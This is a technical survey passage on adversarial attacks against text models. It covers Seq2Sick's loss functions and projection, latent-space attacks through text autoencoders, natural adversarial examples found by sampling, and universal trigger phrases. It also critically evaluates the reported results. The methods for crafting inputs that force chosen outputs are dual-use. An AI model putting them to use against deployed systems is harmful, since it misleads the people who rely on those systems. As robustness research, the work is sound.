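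Replacing a word with a near neighbour can also change the meaning, as "ABC" and "NBC" showed. How serious this problem is depends on which vectors the attacker uses. *TransFool* (Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard, 2023) attacked an English–French translation model, measuring closeness between words with either the translation model's own embeddings or a language model's. The success rates were almost the same, at 68% and 69%, but the altered sentences were more similar to the originals with the language model's embeddings, scoring 0.85 instead of 0.78 on a scale where 1 means identical. This score compares vectors that a separate network computes for whole sentences. A better choice of vectors therefore reduces the change in meaning but doesn't eliminate it.

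Replacing a single word is sometimes enough for a successful attack. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) ties each embedding shift to real words from the start, then replaces only the word with the largest shift. In one example, changing "this" to "that" switched a sentiment classifier's prediction from negative to positive, and few readers would object to the change. According to the paper, earlier methods of shifting embeddings could hardly ever produce such texts because their shifts did not correspond to words.

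### Seq2Sick's loss functions

*Seq2Sick* is the most direct attempt to repair the attack while staying in the space of word embeddings. It targets sequence-to-sequence models, which take one string of words and produce another, as in translation or summarisation. At each output position, such a model computes a logit for every word in its vocabulary and, in the simplest case, outputs the word with the highest logit. Each position therefore works like a classifier with thousands of classes, so the attack can apply a margin loss to it.

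The attack minimises

L(X + δ) + λ · R(δ)

where X is the list of word embeddings in the input, δ is the list of shifts, L is a loss that falls as the attack approaches its goal, and R measures the size of the change. This is Carlini and Wagner's sum with the constant on the distance instead of on the loss.

Cheng and colleagues designed one loss for each of two goals. The first goal is a "non-overlapping" output, which differs from the original output at every position. If the original output had the word sₜ at position t, and zₜ holds the logits there, the loss is

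L = Σₜ max( −ε, zₜ[sₜ] − max{zₜ[y] : y ≠ sₜ} )

If the original third word has a logit of 7 and its closest rival has 5, that position adds 2 to the loss. Once the rival's logit exceeds the original's by ε, the position contributes a constant −ε and no longer affects the optimisation. So ε has the same role as κ in the attack on images.

The second goal is to make chosen keywords appear anywhere in the output. For one keyword k, the loss is

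L = minₜ max( −ε, max{zₜ[y] : y ≠ k} − zₜ[k] )

The margin here is the same as Carlini and Wagner's, with the keyword as the target class. The minimum over t selects the position where the keyword is closest to having the highest logit. If "police" trails the top word by 9, 4 and 6 logits at three positions, the loss is 4 and the attack tries to close the gap at the second position.

When there are several keywords, Cheng and colleagues add up their losses, but two keywords may then compete for the same position. If "police" and "arrest" are both closest to winning at the second position, progress on one sets back the other. The attack avoids this with a mask. As soon as a keyword wins a position, the mask sets the loss there to infinity for the remaining keywords, so their minimum must come from another position.

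### How Seq2Sick keeps to real words

The main fix is to project onto real words after every step of gradient descent instead of once at the end. This is the same technique as clipping pixels to the range from 0 to 1, except that the valid values for a word are separate points rather than a continuous range. With this fix, the model's input is always a real sentence, so the attack can test whether real words achieve its goal and keep searching if they don't.

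Projecting so often can stall the search. In the toy example, a step from "good" to (0.7, 0.1) projects back to "good". The next step starts from the same place with the same gradient, so the search never moves. Sadrizadeh and colleagues warn that such an algorithm can get stuck in a loop of sentences it has already produced. They therefore accept the projected vectors only if they form a new sentence, and otherwise continue from the unprojected ones. A second step of the same size then reaches (0.4, 0.2), which is nearer to "fine" than to "good", and the search finds the word that works. Larger steps would also reach that word, but they can skip good candidates.

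To limit the number of changed words, Cheng and colleagues replace the squared L2 distance with a penalty called the group lasso:

R(δ) = Σᵢ ‖δᵢ‖

The group lasso penalty adds up the lengths of the shifts without squaring them. With ten equally useful words, moving one by 1 gives the same penalty as moving all ten by 0.1. If one word is 25% more useful than the others, the attack can move that word alone by 0.8, for a penalty of 0.8, while getting the same effect from equal shifts to all ten would give a penalty of about 0.98. The attack therefore minimises the penalty by changing the most useful words and leaving the rest exactly where they were. An ordinary lasso would penalise every number separately and might reset 200 of the 300 numbers in a word's vector, which still wouldn't restore the original word. The group lasso treats all the numbers that belong to one word as a unit.

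In each round, the algorithm shortens every shift by a fixed amount and sets any shift shorter than that amount to zero. If the amount is 0.1, a shift of length 1.2 becomes 1.1, and one of length 0.05 becomes 0.

The last addition is a penalty for straying from real word vectors. Cheng and colleagues found that the search often drifted into regions with few or no words, where even the nearest one was far away. They therefore add the distance from each shifted vector to its nearest word w, which gives the full problem:

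minimise L(X + δ) + λ₁ Σᵢ ‖δᵢ‖ + λ₂ Σᵢ min_w ‖xᵢ + δᵢ − w‖
subject to every xᵢ + δᵢ being the vector of a real word

They set both constants to 1 for all the keyword attacks and did not search for the best values, as Carlini and Wagner did for c. The third term is a little odd, because the constraint makes it zero for any sentence the attack can return, so it can have an effect only between a gradient step and the next projection. It may even do harm near the starting point. At (0.7, 0.1) in the toy example, it pulls the vector back towards "good".

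An early version of *Seq2Sick* tested these parts by removing them one at a time, and Bill Zhang's slides on the paper summarise the results. Without projection, the success rate fell to 0% in both summarisation and translation, so the attack needs projection to work. Without the group lasso, the success rate stayed about the same in summarisation and rose in translation, but the attack changed more words. Removing the penalty for straying could lower the success rate in summarisation and affected translation only slightly.

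### What Seq2Sick achieved

Cheng and colleagues attacked a summariser on 1,000 Gigaword sentences averaging 30 words, and an English–German translation model on 500 image captions averaging 11.5 words. Both models were LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sentence one word at a time. The researchers drew the keywords at random from the output vocabulary, leaving out words such as "a" and "the".

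| Goal | Summaries: success | Words changed | Translations: success | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-overlapping output | 86.0% | 2.2 | 89.4% | 3.5 |
| One keyword | 99.8% | 2.0 | 100% | 1.8 |
| Two keywords | 96.5% | 5.0 | 91.0% | 4.0 |
| Three keywords | 43.0% | 8.9 | 69.6% | 5.3 |

This is a large improvement, since the simpler version of the method had failed on every sentence. Forcing one random word into a summary by changing two words out of thirty is also a much more specific result than flipping a sentiment label. But the share of words changed rises quickly with the number of keywords. With three keywords, the attack changed nearly a third of the words in the news sentences and almost half in the captions.

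The non-overlapping results are less impressive than they look. Cheng and colleagues describe the goal as an output that shares no words with the original, but they count an attack as successful whenever the two outputs differ at every position. In one of their examples, the summary "asia 's leaders are a man of the world" became "a vision for the world", which reuses three of its five words from the original in different positions. Even adding a single word to the front of a summary could pass this test, because every later word would shift by one position.

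### Do the altered sentences keep their meaning?

Cheng and colleagues argue that their sentences keep both the grammar and the meaning of the originals. To assess grammar, they measured perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text. On DUC2003, another set of news sentences, perplexity was 102 for the originals and 114 after the non-overlapping attack. It was 160 after the one-keyword attack and 352 after the two-keyword attack, and they give no figure for three keywords.

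The first of these increases is small, but the last is hard to reconcile with the claim that the sentences keep their structure. Perplexity is an average over all the words, and the two-keyword attack changed only 5.6 of about 35 words. If those words account for the whole increase, each made its sentence roughly 2,700 times less probable.

The evidence that the attack preserves meaning is even weaker. Cheng and colleagues ran a commercial sentiment classifier on 500 sentences from DUC2003 and found that the attack had changed the sentiment of only 2.2% of them. They conclude that almost all the adversarial examples keep their "semantic classification". But a news sentence's subject, verb and facts can all change without changing its sentiment.

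In one example, the attack aimed to get the keywords "police" and "arrest" into the summary of a sentence about North Korea. The sentence reported that the country faced another winter without enough food, and that malnourished people there could die of illnesses that doctors can normally cure. The attack changed its opening from "north korea is entering its fourth winter" to "north detectives is apprehended its fourth winter". The result is ungrammatical and no longer mentions Korea, but it is still about hunger and death, so a sentiment classifier would most likely still classify it as negative. In another example, the attack changed "nursing a respiratory infection", in a sentence about Boris Yeltsin staying at home, to "cops cops respiratory infection".

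These examples also raise doubt about whether the summariser made a mistake at all. The attacker asked for "police" and "arrest", and the attack put "detectives", "apprehended" and "cops" into the input. Cheng and colleagues noticed that the inserted words tend to occur alongside the keywords in the training data, and they blame the model for failing to focus on the right part of the sentence. A simpler reading is that the model summarised what it was given. The translation examples look similar. The attack wrote "dog" into the English caption to make the German words for "dog" and "sits" appear.

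The same goes for a sentence saying that Slobodan Milosevic "has ordered most units of his army back to their barracks" and might avoid a NATO attack. The attack replaced "ordered" with "jean-sebastien", and the summary changed from "milosevic orders army back to barracks" to "nato may not attack kosovo", which is a fair summary of the part that still made sense. A person is supposed to judge an adversarial example the same way as the original input, and many of these sentences don't meet that condition.

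Seq2Sick became a common baseline for later attacks, including T3. Sadrizadeh and colleagues tested it independently, adapting it to worsen translations in any way. They counted a success when the translation's BLEU score, which measures its overlap with a reference translation, fell by more than half. Seq2Sick succeeded on 24% to 36% of sentences, with similarity scores of about 0.67 to 0.78. Their own attack, TransFool, succeeded on 58% to 74%, with scores of 0.83 or more, and human judges rated its sentences as more fluent and closer in meaning to the originals.

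The comparison isn't neutral, since Sadrizadeh and colleagues were promoting a rival method and using Seq2Sick for a purpose it wasn't designed for. Their example is still consistent with the original ones. Seq2Sick changed a sentence beginning "The most eager is Oregon, which is enlisting 5,000 drivers" to "The most buzz is FREE, which is chooseing Games comments". TransFool changed only "Oregon" to "Quebec". This is far more fluent but changes the factual claim, so a high similarity score does not guarantee the same meaning either.

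Cheng and colleagues conclude from their results that sequence-to-sequence models are intrinsically more robust than image classifiers, because the inputs are discrete and the possible outputs almost unlimited. They also report that success with one keyword was 17% lower against a transformer, the newer type of network behind today's language models, and take this as a sign that transformers are more robust. Both conclusions go further than the evidence. Discrete text makes changes easier for people to notice, as they say, but it also makes the search harder. A 43% success rate with three keywords could reflect a search that gets stuck between words as easily as a model that resists attack.

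## What must a latent space for sentences be like for an attack to run through it?

Seq2Sick moves each word's vector separately, and nothing in its objective measures whether the words fit together. An attacker can instead encode the whole sentence x as a latent vector z₀, move that vector, and let a trained decoder turn it back into text. If E is the encoder, G the decoder and f the margin loss of the classifier under attack, the problem becomes

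minimise ‖z − z₀‖² + c · f(G(z)), with z₀ = E(x)

The decoder turns any value of the unrestricted vector z into real tokens, much as tanh keeps pixels within their valid range, so no projection is needed. A decoder trained on ordinary text also favours words that go together, so it should be unlikely to output "a children is", whatever the value of z.

### Four requirements

The decoder has to return the original sentence when z = z₀. Otherwise, the text has changed before the optimiser takes its first step.

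Vectors near z₀ must decode to sentences similar to the original. The distance term keeps z close to z₀, but it compares vectors, not texts, so without this property it would not limit how much the text changes.

The search also has to stay in regions where the decoder works. A decoder learns from the vectors that the encoder produces for real sentences, and between those vectors there may be large gaps where its output is unpredictable.

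Finally, gradients must pass from the classifier back to z. Most text decoders pick the most probable word at each position and use it to predict the next one. A small shift in z changes the probabilities smoothly, but the chosen word changes abruptly if at all, which blocks the gradient. An attacker can search by trial and error, or replace the choice of word with a smooth approximation, as T3 does. *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues, 2015) describes a third option, a decoder that doesn't take its previous words as input. Its output probabilities are differentiable with respect to z, but its samples read like "i i hear some of of of".

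### Perfect reconstruction, arbitrary layout

A plain autoencoder, trained only to reproduce its input, easily meets the first requirement but tends to fail the second. Bowman and colleagues encoded "i went to the store to buy some groceries" and "horses are my favorite animal", then decoded points on the straight line between the two vectors. The results included "horses are to buy any groceries" and "horses the favorite any animal".

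Shen, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *Educating Text Autoencoders*, explain why good reconstruction doesn't prevent this. Suppose the encoder must place four short reviews at the points 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line. It could put "good food" and "great food" at 0 and 1, or far apart at 0 and 11. The decoder can learn to return all four reviews equally well in either case, because the reconstruction loss doesn't measure how similar the reviews are to one another. Shen and colleagues prove that every one-to-one assignment of training sentences to a given set of points has the same best possible loss.

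Their proof assumes that the decoder is smooth, in the sense that

|log p(x|z₁) − log p(x|z₂)| ≤ L · ‖z₁ − z₂‖

If L is 10, a step of length 0.1 changes the log-probability of the original sentence by at most 1, so its probability falls by at most a factor of about 2.7. This bound limits how quickly the original sentence's probability can fall as z moves, but not which sentence replaces it.

The proof also assumes an encoder that can learn any mapping. Real encoders can't, so in practice the layout need not be completely random, but it can still be poor. Shen and colleagues made five clusters of 100 binary sequences each and trained an autoencoder on them that also had to spread its latent vectors out like samples from a Gaussian distribution. It reconstructed all 500 sequences perfectly but mixed the clusters together in the latent space.

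### Variational autoencoders, and decoders that ignore the vector

A variational autoencoder (VAE) encodes each sentence as a small cloud instead of a point. For every dimension of the latent space, the encoder gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the decoder receives a random sample from that distribution. The decoder therefore has to return the sentence from anywhere in the cloud. Left alone, the encoder would shrink σ towards zero and turn the clouds back into points, so the training loss adds a penalty for each dimension:

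½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

This penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a standard Gaussian. For a dimension with μ = 1, the penalty is 1.25 when σ = 0.3 and 4.6 when σ = 0.01. It pushes the clouds to be wide and close to the origin, so that they fill the space.

In Bowman and colleagues' VAE, one path between two random points ran from "i want to talk to you" through "i want to be with you" and "i do n't want to be with you" to "she did n't want to be with him". Every sentence on the path is grammatical, but two neighbouring ones have opposite meanings. An attacker who took that step would have changed the sentence's meaning, so the result would not be an adversarial example.

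Training can reduce the KL penalty to zero by making the encoder give μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every sentence, which makes the vector pure noise. The decoder can then predict each word from the preceding words alone, like an ordinary language model. Almost all of Bowman and colleagues' straightforward training runs ended in this state, now called posterior collapse. Posterior collapse rules out a latent-space attack because moving z no longer changes the text and almost no gradient passes through the decoder.

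As remedies, Bowman and colleagues raised the weight of the KL penalty gradually from zero, so that the encoder had time to put information into the vector, and hid some of the previous words from the decoder during training. On a standard language-modelling test, the vector still carried little information, with the KL term making up only 2 of a total loss of 101.

Even a VAE that uses its latent vector may not return the sentence it was given. In one example, "i went to the kitchen" came back unchanged, but "how are you doing?" became "what are you doing?" and "we looked out at the setting sun" became "they were laughing at the same time". On restaurant reviews, Shen and colleagues found that a standard VAE's reconstructions had a BLEU score (a measure of word overlap, here out of 100) close to 0, and that hiding words from the decoder raised it to 12.8 at best.

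Reducing the weight β of the KL penalty improves reconstruction but makes the latent space less smooth. *Natural Language Generation with Neural Variational Models* (2018) found that a VAE with a constant weight of 0.001 behaved much like a plain autoencoder, and that better reconstruction typically came with a less continuous space. According to *Interpretable Sentence Representation with Variational Autoencoders and Attention* (2023), the most effective simple fix for collapse is to combine gradually increasing the weight with a threshold below which the KL penalty has no effect.

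### ARAE

*Adversarially Regularized Autoencoders* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduces a model, ARAE, that gives each sentence a single vector instead of a random cloud. It adds two networks to the autoencoder. A generator turns random noise into vectors, and a critic learns to score the encoder's vectors differently from the generator's. Training alternates between improving the reconstruction, improving the critic, and adjusting the encoder and generator so that the critic can't tell their vectors apart. The encoder then has to produce vectors that a fairly simple network could also produce from noise, which discourages an irregular layout. *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (2017) runs an early attack on text through this model.

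ARAE gives up some reconstruction accuracy for its regularity. Zhao and colleagues measured reconstruction error as the average negative log-probability that the decoder gave to the original sentence. With intact input, the error was 1.06 for a plain autoencoder and 2.19 for ARAE, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 35% and 11% for the whole sentence. ARAE did better than the plain autoencoder when the input was scrambled, with an error of 7.47 against 9.97 after four word swaps. Given "Pets down the galloping street", a scrambled version of "Pets galloping down the street", the plain autoencoder returned "Pets riding the down galloping". ARAE returned a fluent sentence but added a ravine that wasn't in the original: "Pets congregate down the street near a ravine".

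The evidence on how well ARAE keeps similar sentences together is mixed. Zhao and colleagues report that sentences a few edits apart had vectors pointing in much more similar directions than in a plain autoencoder. Shen and colleagues ran a stricter test on restaurant reviews. They took the ten sentences closest to each review in wording and found that fewer than 1% were also among its nearest neighbours in ARAE's latent space. The two results are compatible, because the first test doesn't check whether unrelated sentences are just as close. Only a good result on the second test would reassure an attacker, and ARAE did badly on it, although that test used different data and comes from a paper that proposes a rival model.

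### Denoising

Shen and colleagues train that rival model, an autoencoder, to reconstruct each complete sentence from a copy in which each word has been deleted with a probability of 0.3. "The food is good" and "the food is great" both become "the food is" if the last word is deleted. The encoder then gives them the same vector, and the decoder has to assign high probability to both originals from that vector. Since a smooth decoder can't change its output abruptly, the best layout puts the two sentences close together and unrelated ones far away. Shen and colleagues prove this for simple cases, and in the experiment with binary sequences, denoising kept the five clusters apart without making reconstruction worse.

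On real reviews, the denoising model found 1.5 to 2 times as many of the true neighbours as the same model without denoising. For a review praising an "attentive and personable" waitress, the model without denoising returned neighbours that included "my cashier did not smile, barely said hello". The nearest neighbour with denoising was a review of a manager who was "very very attentive and personable".

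They also compared the models by adding a fixed vector meant to switch a sentence between past and present tense. Given "had they informed me of the charge i would n't have waited", the denoising model produced "they have informed me of the charge i have n't waited", and ARAE produced "amazing egg of the may i actually!" Even the denoising model, whose latent space had the best layout in this comparison, changed the tense successfully in only 44.6% of the sentences in a human evaluation.

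### Empty regions

In *On Variational Learning of Controllable Representations for Text without Supervision*, Xu, Cheung and Cao (2019) studied what happens when a vector moves further. They trained a VAE with 80 latent dimensions on restaurant reviews and found one dimension that predicted a review's sentiment with about 75% accuracy. They then changed only that dimension to reverse the sentiment. The table shows how often a classifier labelled the new sentence with the opposite sentiment and how much the new sentence overlapped with the original. The examples start from the sentence "the pizza is offered without toppings and it's lacking in flavor".

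| Shift | Sentiment reversed | BLEU with original | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation | 26.8% | 27.9 | "the pizza is offered in toppings and it's lacking in pittsburgh sauce" |
| Two standard deviations | 57.5% | 11.7 | "the pizza is more than fresh and your food is lacking in flavor" |
| To the most extreme value seen in training | 88.1% | 4.6 | "the service is a great cut and the food is top notch" |

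Reversing a review's sentiment requires changing some words, so part of the fall in BLEU is unavoidable. But human writers who rewrote reviews from the same source reversed the sentiment in 70.1% of cases with a BLEU of 25.3, far above the VAE's BLEU at comparable success rates.

Xu and colleagues' explanation is that the shifted vectors land in regions that training never covered. To test this, they estimated the density of training data around 1,000 test vectors before and after the shift, and found that larger shifts moved the vectors to sparser regions. They also used a method from topology to map the dense part of the space. It was a single connected piece for a VAE trained on images, but for one trained on text it was many separate pieces at every scale they tried. A straight step between two sentences in the text VAE's space is therefore more likely to cross a gap.

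Their remedy supports this explanation. They confined part of the vector to a triangle and added a training term that spreads the sentences across it, then reversed the sentiment by moving that part to a corner. This succeeded on 60.2% of reviews with a BLEU of 33.7, and the pizza became "full of spicy" and "delicious". Without the added term, the success rate fell to 12.3%.

Sparse regions can produce readable sentences as well as nonsense. When Bowman and colleagues sampled unlikely vectors, the decoder produced mostly grammatical sentences with a clear topic, such as one about a "circular dais perched atop the gleaming marble columns". The pizza review likewise turned into a readable comment about service. An attacker may therefore get a sentence that is acceptably grammatical but has lost the original content, and a fluency check such as perplexity would not catch the loss.

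An optimiser is more exposed to this problem than a random step is. The margin loss falls for any output that the classifier labels as the attacker wants, including a fluent sentence that deserves the new label. Only the distance term keeps the search near z₀, and staying near offers little protection if a gap begins close to z₀.

### What latent distance measures

Latent distance reflects whatever similarity the training rewarded. Denoising by word deletion brings together sentences that share words, such as "I love this place" and "I do not love this place", even if their meanings are opposite. Shen and colleagues' neighbour test also scores shared words, so it can't show that neighbours share a meaning. In Bowman and colleagues' VAE, the vectors mostly captured sentence length and parts of speech, so "the pain was unbearable" could end up near "the thought made me smile". To make latent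 distance stand for meaning, an attacker would have to train the encoder on pairs of sentences with the same meaning. Otherwise, they would have to check the meaning after decoding.

Reconstruction errors also change the sentence, but the distance term doesn't count them. If z stays at z₀, the distance is zero even when the decoder returns a different sentence. A decoder that gets 99% of tokens right, with independent errors, returns a 30-token sentence intact only 74% of the time, and one that gets 99.9% right does so 97% of the time. If a reconstruction error changes the classifier's label, the attack may record a success that the optimiser didn't cause. Decoding z₀ and classifying the result would reveal such cases. The appended-sentence attack is less vulnerable to this problem because the original text never passes through the autoencoder.

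### Text autoencoders in 2025 and 2026

Newer text autoencoders reconstruct text far better. Researchers build them mainly for language models that generate vectors and then decode them into text. These models often generate the vectors by diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step. The generated vectors never exactly match those an encoder would have produced, so the decoder has to tolerate small errors, as it must for an attack to work.

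In *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) encoded four tokens at a time. Ten numbers per group of four were enough to recover more than 99.9% of tokens, but a small shift in those numbers could produce completely unrelated text. Adding an ordinary KL penalty made 71 of 128 dimensions collapse. They fixed this by setting a minimum KL value for each dimension, and also hid 15% of the input tokens and 15% of the latent numbers during training. With 128 dimensions, the decoder still recovered more than 99.9% of tokens under random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.3 in each dimension. Raising the weight of the KL penalty from 0.001 to 0.1 reduced accuracy to about 99%.

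Shao and colleagues encode and decode each group of four tokens separately, so a 30-token sentence needs eight vectors. This is a drawback for an attacker because the decoder cannot make the end of one group agree with the start of the next, so it supplies little of the grammar that a sentence decoder would.

In *Compressed and Smooth Latent Space for Text Diffusion Modeling*, Meshchaninov, Chimbulatov and colleagues (2025) compressed much longer texts, of 512 tokens, into 16 vectors of 768 numbers each. They recovered every token, but again perfect reconstruction did not make the space smooth. They then trained the autoencoder to withstand missing and noisy information. The improved decoder reconstructed 128-token texts almost perfectly under noise with a standard deviation of 1. Texts decoded from points between two encodings also stayed more fluent than with the plain version, although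 their perplexity still rose.

They also measured how much a vector produced by a diffusion model changes when it is decoded into text and encoded again. The improved training reduced the mean squared difference from 0.721 to 0.499, which is still far from zero. An attacker's optimised vector could change in the same way, and its distance from z₀ would then differ from that of the sentence the classifier reads.

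Three papers from May 2026 give a similar picture:

- *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) reports nearly perfect reconstruction without noise and an accuracy of about 0.92 at a moderate noise level, followed by a gradual decline.
- *DiLaDiff* (2026) finds that token recovery stops improving once the latent sequence is about half as long as the text. A larger space without stronger regularisation was harder for a diffusion model to learn. Its decoder also adds randomness of its own, so one vector can give several different sentences.
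- *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) decodes 101 points on the line between each of 100 pairs of texts. All four latent spaces it compares reconstruct the ends accurately. In the middle, training the encoder together with the diffusion model cut the peak perplexity to about a third of its value with a fixed encoder.

These results largely solve reconstruction, but a decoder can tolerate noise without being smooth. If it returns the same text despite noise, the wide region around each encoding is flat, so an attacker has to take a larger step to change the text, and the noise test doesn't show what the text changes into. The noise is also random, while an attacker chooses the direction of the step, and text decoders may be as sensitive to that difference as image classifiers are.

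### Latent-space attacks on images

Attackers also use latent spaces for images, although they could alter the pixels directly because gradients reach them. In an early example, *LatentPoison*, Creswell, Bharath and Sengupta (2017) learned a single vector that removed the smile from most decoded faces when added to the encodings of smiling faces. The classifier's label changed because the faces had stopped smiling, so these are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. A latent attack on a positive film review can go wrong in the same way, by turning it into a review that really is negative.

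*Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov et al., 2026) uses the autoencoder from the image generator Stable Diffusion to make adversarial images that transfer better between classifiers. The decoder turns small latent shifts into broad, smooth changes instead of fine noise. Images built against ResNet-50 fooled the tested classifiers 89.9% of the time on average, compared with 83.4% for the best earlier attack. The advantage came from transformer-based classifiers. The attack succeeded 71.3% of the time on one of these, compared with 49.5% for the best alternative, but an earlier attack did better on several older convolutional networks.

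Shaar and colleagues still measure the change in pixels, after decoding, and penalise any pixel that changes by more than 16 steps out of 255. They argue that a limit on latent distance has no principled relation to a limit on pixel changes. Because they compare the decoded image with the original, the measured change includes the autoencoder's reconstruction errors. The penalty is soft, so some pixels can exceed the limit. An attacker on text, however, has no comparably good way to measure the change in a decoded sentence.

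## How can an attacker search the latent space of a text generator?

A text decoder blocks gradients each time it picks a word, so the simplest way to search its latent space is trial and error. The attacker shifts a latent vector at random, decodes it, and checks whether the classifier's answer has changed. Zhengli Zhao, Dheeru Dua and Sameer Singh do this in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, with ARAE as the generator. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2020) uses the same kind of generator but follows gradients through it to find one phrase that misleads a classifier on many texts.

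### An inverter for the generator

ARAE's generator turns random noise, here 100 numbers, into a code of 300 numbers, which the decoder turns into a sentence. The attacker already has a sentence and needs the noise that would produce it. The encoder can convert the sentence into its code, but ARAE has no component that maps the code back to the noise.

Zhao, Dua and Singh therefore train one more network, the inverter, after the rest of the model. Its loss has two parts. The first measures how much a real sentence's code changes when the inverter turns it into noise and the generator turns that noise back into a code. The second compares random noise with the noise that the inverter recovers from the generated codes. This second part keeps the inverter's output similar to the Gaussian noise that the generator was trained on, so a search from that output starts in a region where the generator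 should work.

They define a natural adversarial example as the decoded sentence G(z*), where z* solves

minimise ‖z − z′‖
subject to f(G(z)) ≠ f(x)

Here z′ is the inverter's vector for the original sentence x, G is the generator and decoder together, and f gives the classifier's predicted class. Carlini and Wagner had to replace a similar condition with a smooth penalty so that they could use gradient descent. Zhao, Dua and Singh leave the condition as it is because sampling can handle it directly.

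### Sampling instead of gradients

The basic search draws 100 random vectors at distances of up to 0.01 from z′, decodes them and submits the sentences to the classifier. If none changes the classifier's answer, the search draws another 100 at distances between 0.01 and 0.02, and so on outwards. It stops after the first round with a success and returns the success closest to z′.

This works on any system that returns an answer, including random forests, which have no gradients, and commercial services whose weights are secret. The decoder can also pick words in the usual way, with no smooth approximation.

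The basic search needs many queries. Adversarial examples for the strongest text classifier in the experiments lay 0.26 from z′ on average. The search would need about 26 rounds to reach that distance, or 2,600 queries for one short sentence.

Random steps are also inefficient in 100 dimensions. If a single direction changes the classifier's answer, almost all random steps are nearly at right angles to it. A random step of length 1 typically moves about 0.1 along that direction, and the best of 100 such steps moves about 0.25. The search may therefore have to go three or four times as far as a gradient step would. The distance it finds is still an upper bound on the classifier's robustness, but possibly a loose one.

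A faster procedure, the hybrid shrinking search, starts by sampling a wide range of distances, say from 0 to 1. If the closest success is at 0.6, the search samples again from 0 to 0.6. If a round fails, the next one covers only the outer half of the range, where success is more likely. Once the range is narrower than 0.01, the search moves inwards ring by ring until a set number of rings in a row produce no successes. Zhao, Dua and Singh got similar results about four times faster this way.

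Neither procedure checks what the new sentence means. The basic search also has no outer limit, so if it finds no adversarial sentence near z′, it keeps widening until the generator produces a sentence whose correct answer differs from the original's.

### Is the man still not winning a race?

The main test on text used SNLI, a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) built it for *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* by showing workers the caption of a photo and asking for three more: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. The original caption is the premise and the new one is the hypothesis. A classifier has to label each pair as entailment, neutral or contradiction.

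Zhao, Dua and Singh changed only the hypothesis. They attacked three classifiers on 1,260 test sentences:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Average distance to the adversarial example | How often it needed the largest shift of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word embeddings | 62.0% | 0.12 | 15% |
| LSTM | 69.6% | 0.14 | 18% |
| TreeLSTM, which also uses each sentence's grammatical structure | 89.0% | 0.26 | 66% |

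They conclude that it takes larger changes to fool more accurate classifiers, and that an attacker or a developer could use the distance to compare classifiers without labelled data.

In the main example, the premise is "The man wearing blue jean shorts is grilling" and the hypothesis is "The man is walking his dog", a contradiction. A small change to the hypothesis, "The person is walking a dog", made the LSTM label the pair as entailment. Fooling the TreeLSTM required a larger change, to "A man is winning a race", which it labelled neutral.

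The correct label is probably still contradiction, because both sentences are supposed to describe the same photo and a man at a grill isn't winning a race. "A man" could conceivably refer to somebody else in the picture. The TreeLSTM therefore made a real mistake, even though the new sentence is almost unrelated to the old one.

But contradiction is the easiest label to preserve. Bowman and colleagues warn that if any two sentences are assumed to describe the same event, even unrelated ones count as contradictions, such as one about a Supreme Court appointment and one about a sandwich for lunch. Almost any replacement for the dog walk would have kept the label, so this example is weak evidence that the search stays close to the original meaning.

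Neutral sentences have no such protection. For the premise "The man walks among the large trees", the hypothesis "The man is lost in the woods" is neutral. The attack on the TreeLSTM changed the hypothesis to "The man is lost in a bed", which the TreeLSTM correctly classified as a contradiction. The attack on the embedding classifier changed "in the woods" to "at the woods", which corrected the classifier's label from contradiction to neutral. This still counts as a success because the definition compares the classifier's new label with its old one, not with the correct one. Of the three attacks on this pair, only the one on the LSTM caused a clear mistake. The LSTM classified "The man is crying in the woods" as a contradiction.

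These cases also make it harder to rank classifiers. A perfect classifier would change its answer only when the right answer changed, so the search would return a large distance for it without finding any adversarial examples. Zhao, Dua and Singh say they assume that small shifts preserve the label, and they acknowledge that larger ones sometimes change it.

Their human ratings fit this reading. In a pilot study with 20 sentence pairs and four responses per question, people judged 86% of the sentences generated to attack the LSTM to be grammatical and 81% to be similar to the original. For the TreeLSTM, the figures were 78% and 58%. Participants weren't asked the most important question, whether the label still held.

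Wang and colleagues later objected that the method cannot explicitly control the quality of its sentences. In *CAT-Gen*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) show it changing "two friends waiting for a family together" to "the two workers are married". They were promoting a rival method and chose the examples themselves, but a search that checks only the classifier's output could easily produce such results.

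*CAT-Gen* searches only over a property that should not affect the label. To attack a sentiment classifier, it tries to rewrite a product review for each of nine other product categories and keeps the version that raises the classifier's loss most. This search is much smaller, but it still depends on the decoder. When the decoder changed "amazing knife" to "amazing case" in one review, it also changed "only switched because" to "only problem because", which makes the review less favourable.

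### Searching for translation errors

Zhao, Dua and Singh also ran their search on the October 2017 version of Google Translate. A translator does not output a class label, so they replaced the condition f(G(z)) ≠ f(x) with a test of the German output.

One test searched for a sentence whose German translation would contain "stehen" ("stand"). The search changed "A man and woman sitting on the sidewalk" to "A man and woman stand on the bench", and the translation contained "stehen". The researchers concede that this reveals no weakness, since the translation is correct.

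In another test, the attack had to find an English sentence with two verbs whose German translation contained only one of them. It found "People sitting in a living room eating", which Google Translate mistranslated by merging "living room" and "eating" into a single noun. This is much better evidence because the test compares the translation with the new English sentence, so it finds a real error however far that sentence has moved from the original.

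### One phrase for many texts

The text attacks described so far compute a new change for every input. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, instead look for a universal trigger, a short string of tokens that pushes a model towards a chosen output when it is added to any input. The trigger t minimises

the average over texts x of loss(target, f(t; x))

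where "t; x" means the trigger followed by the text. An attacker needs the model's gradients only while building the trigger, and can then give it to anyone.

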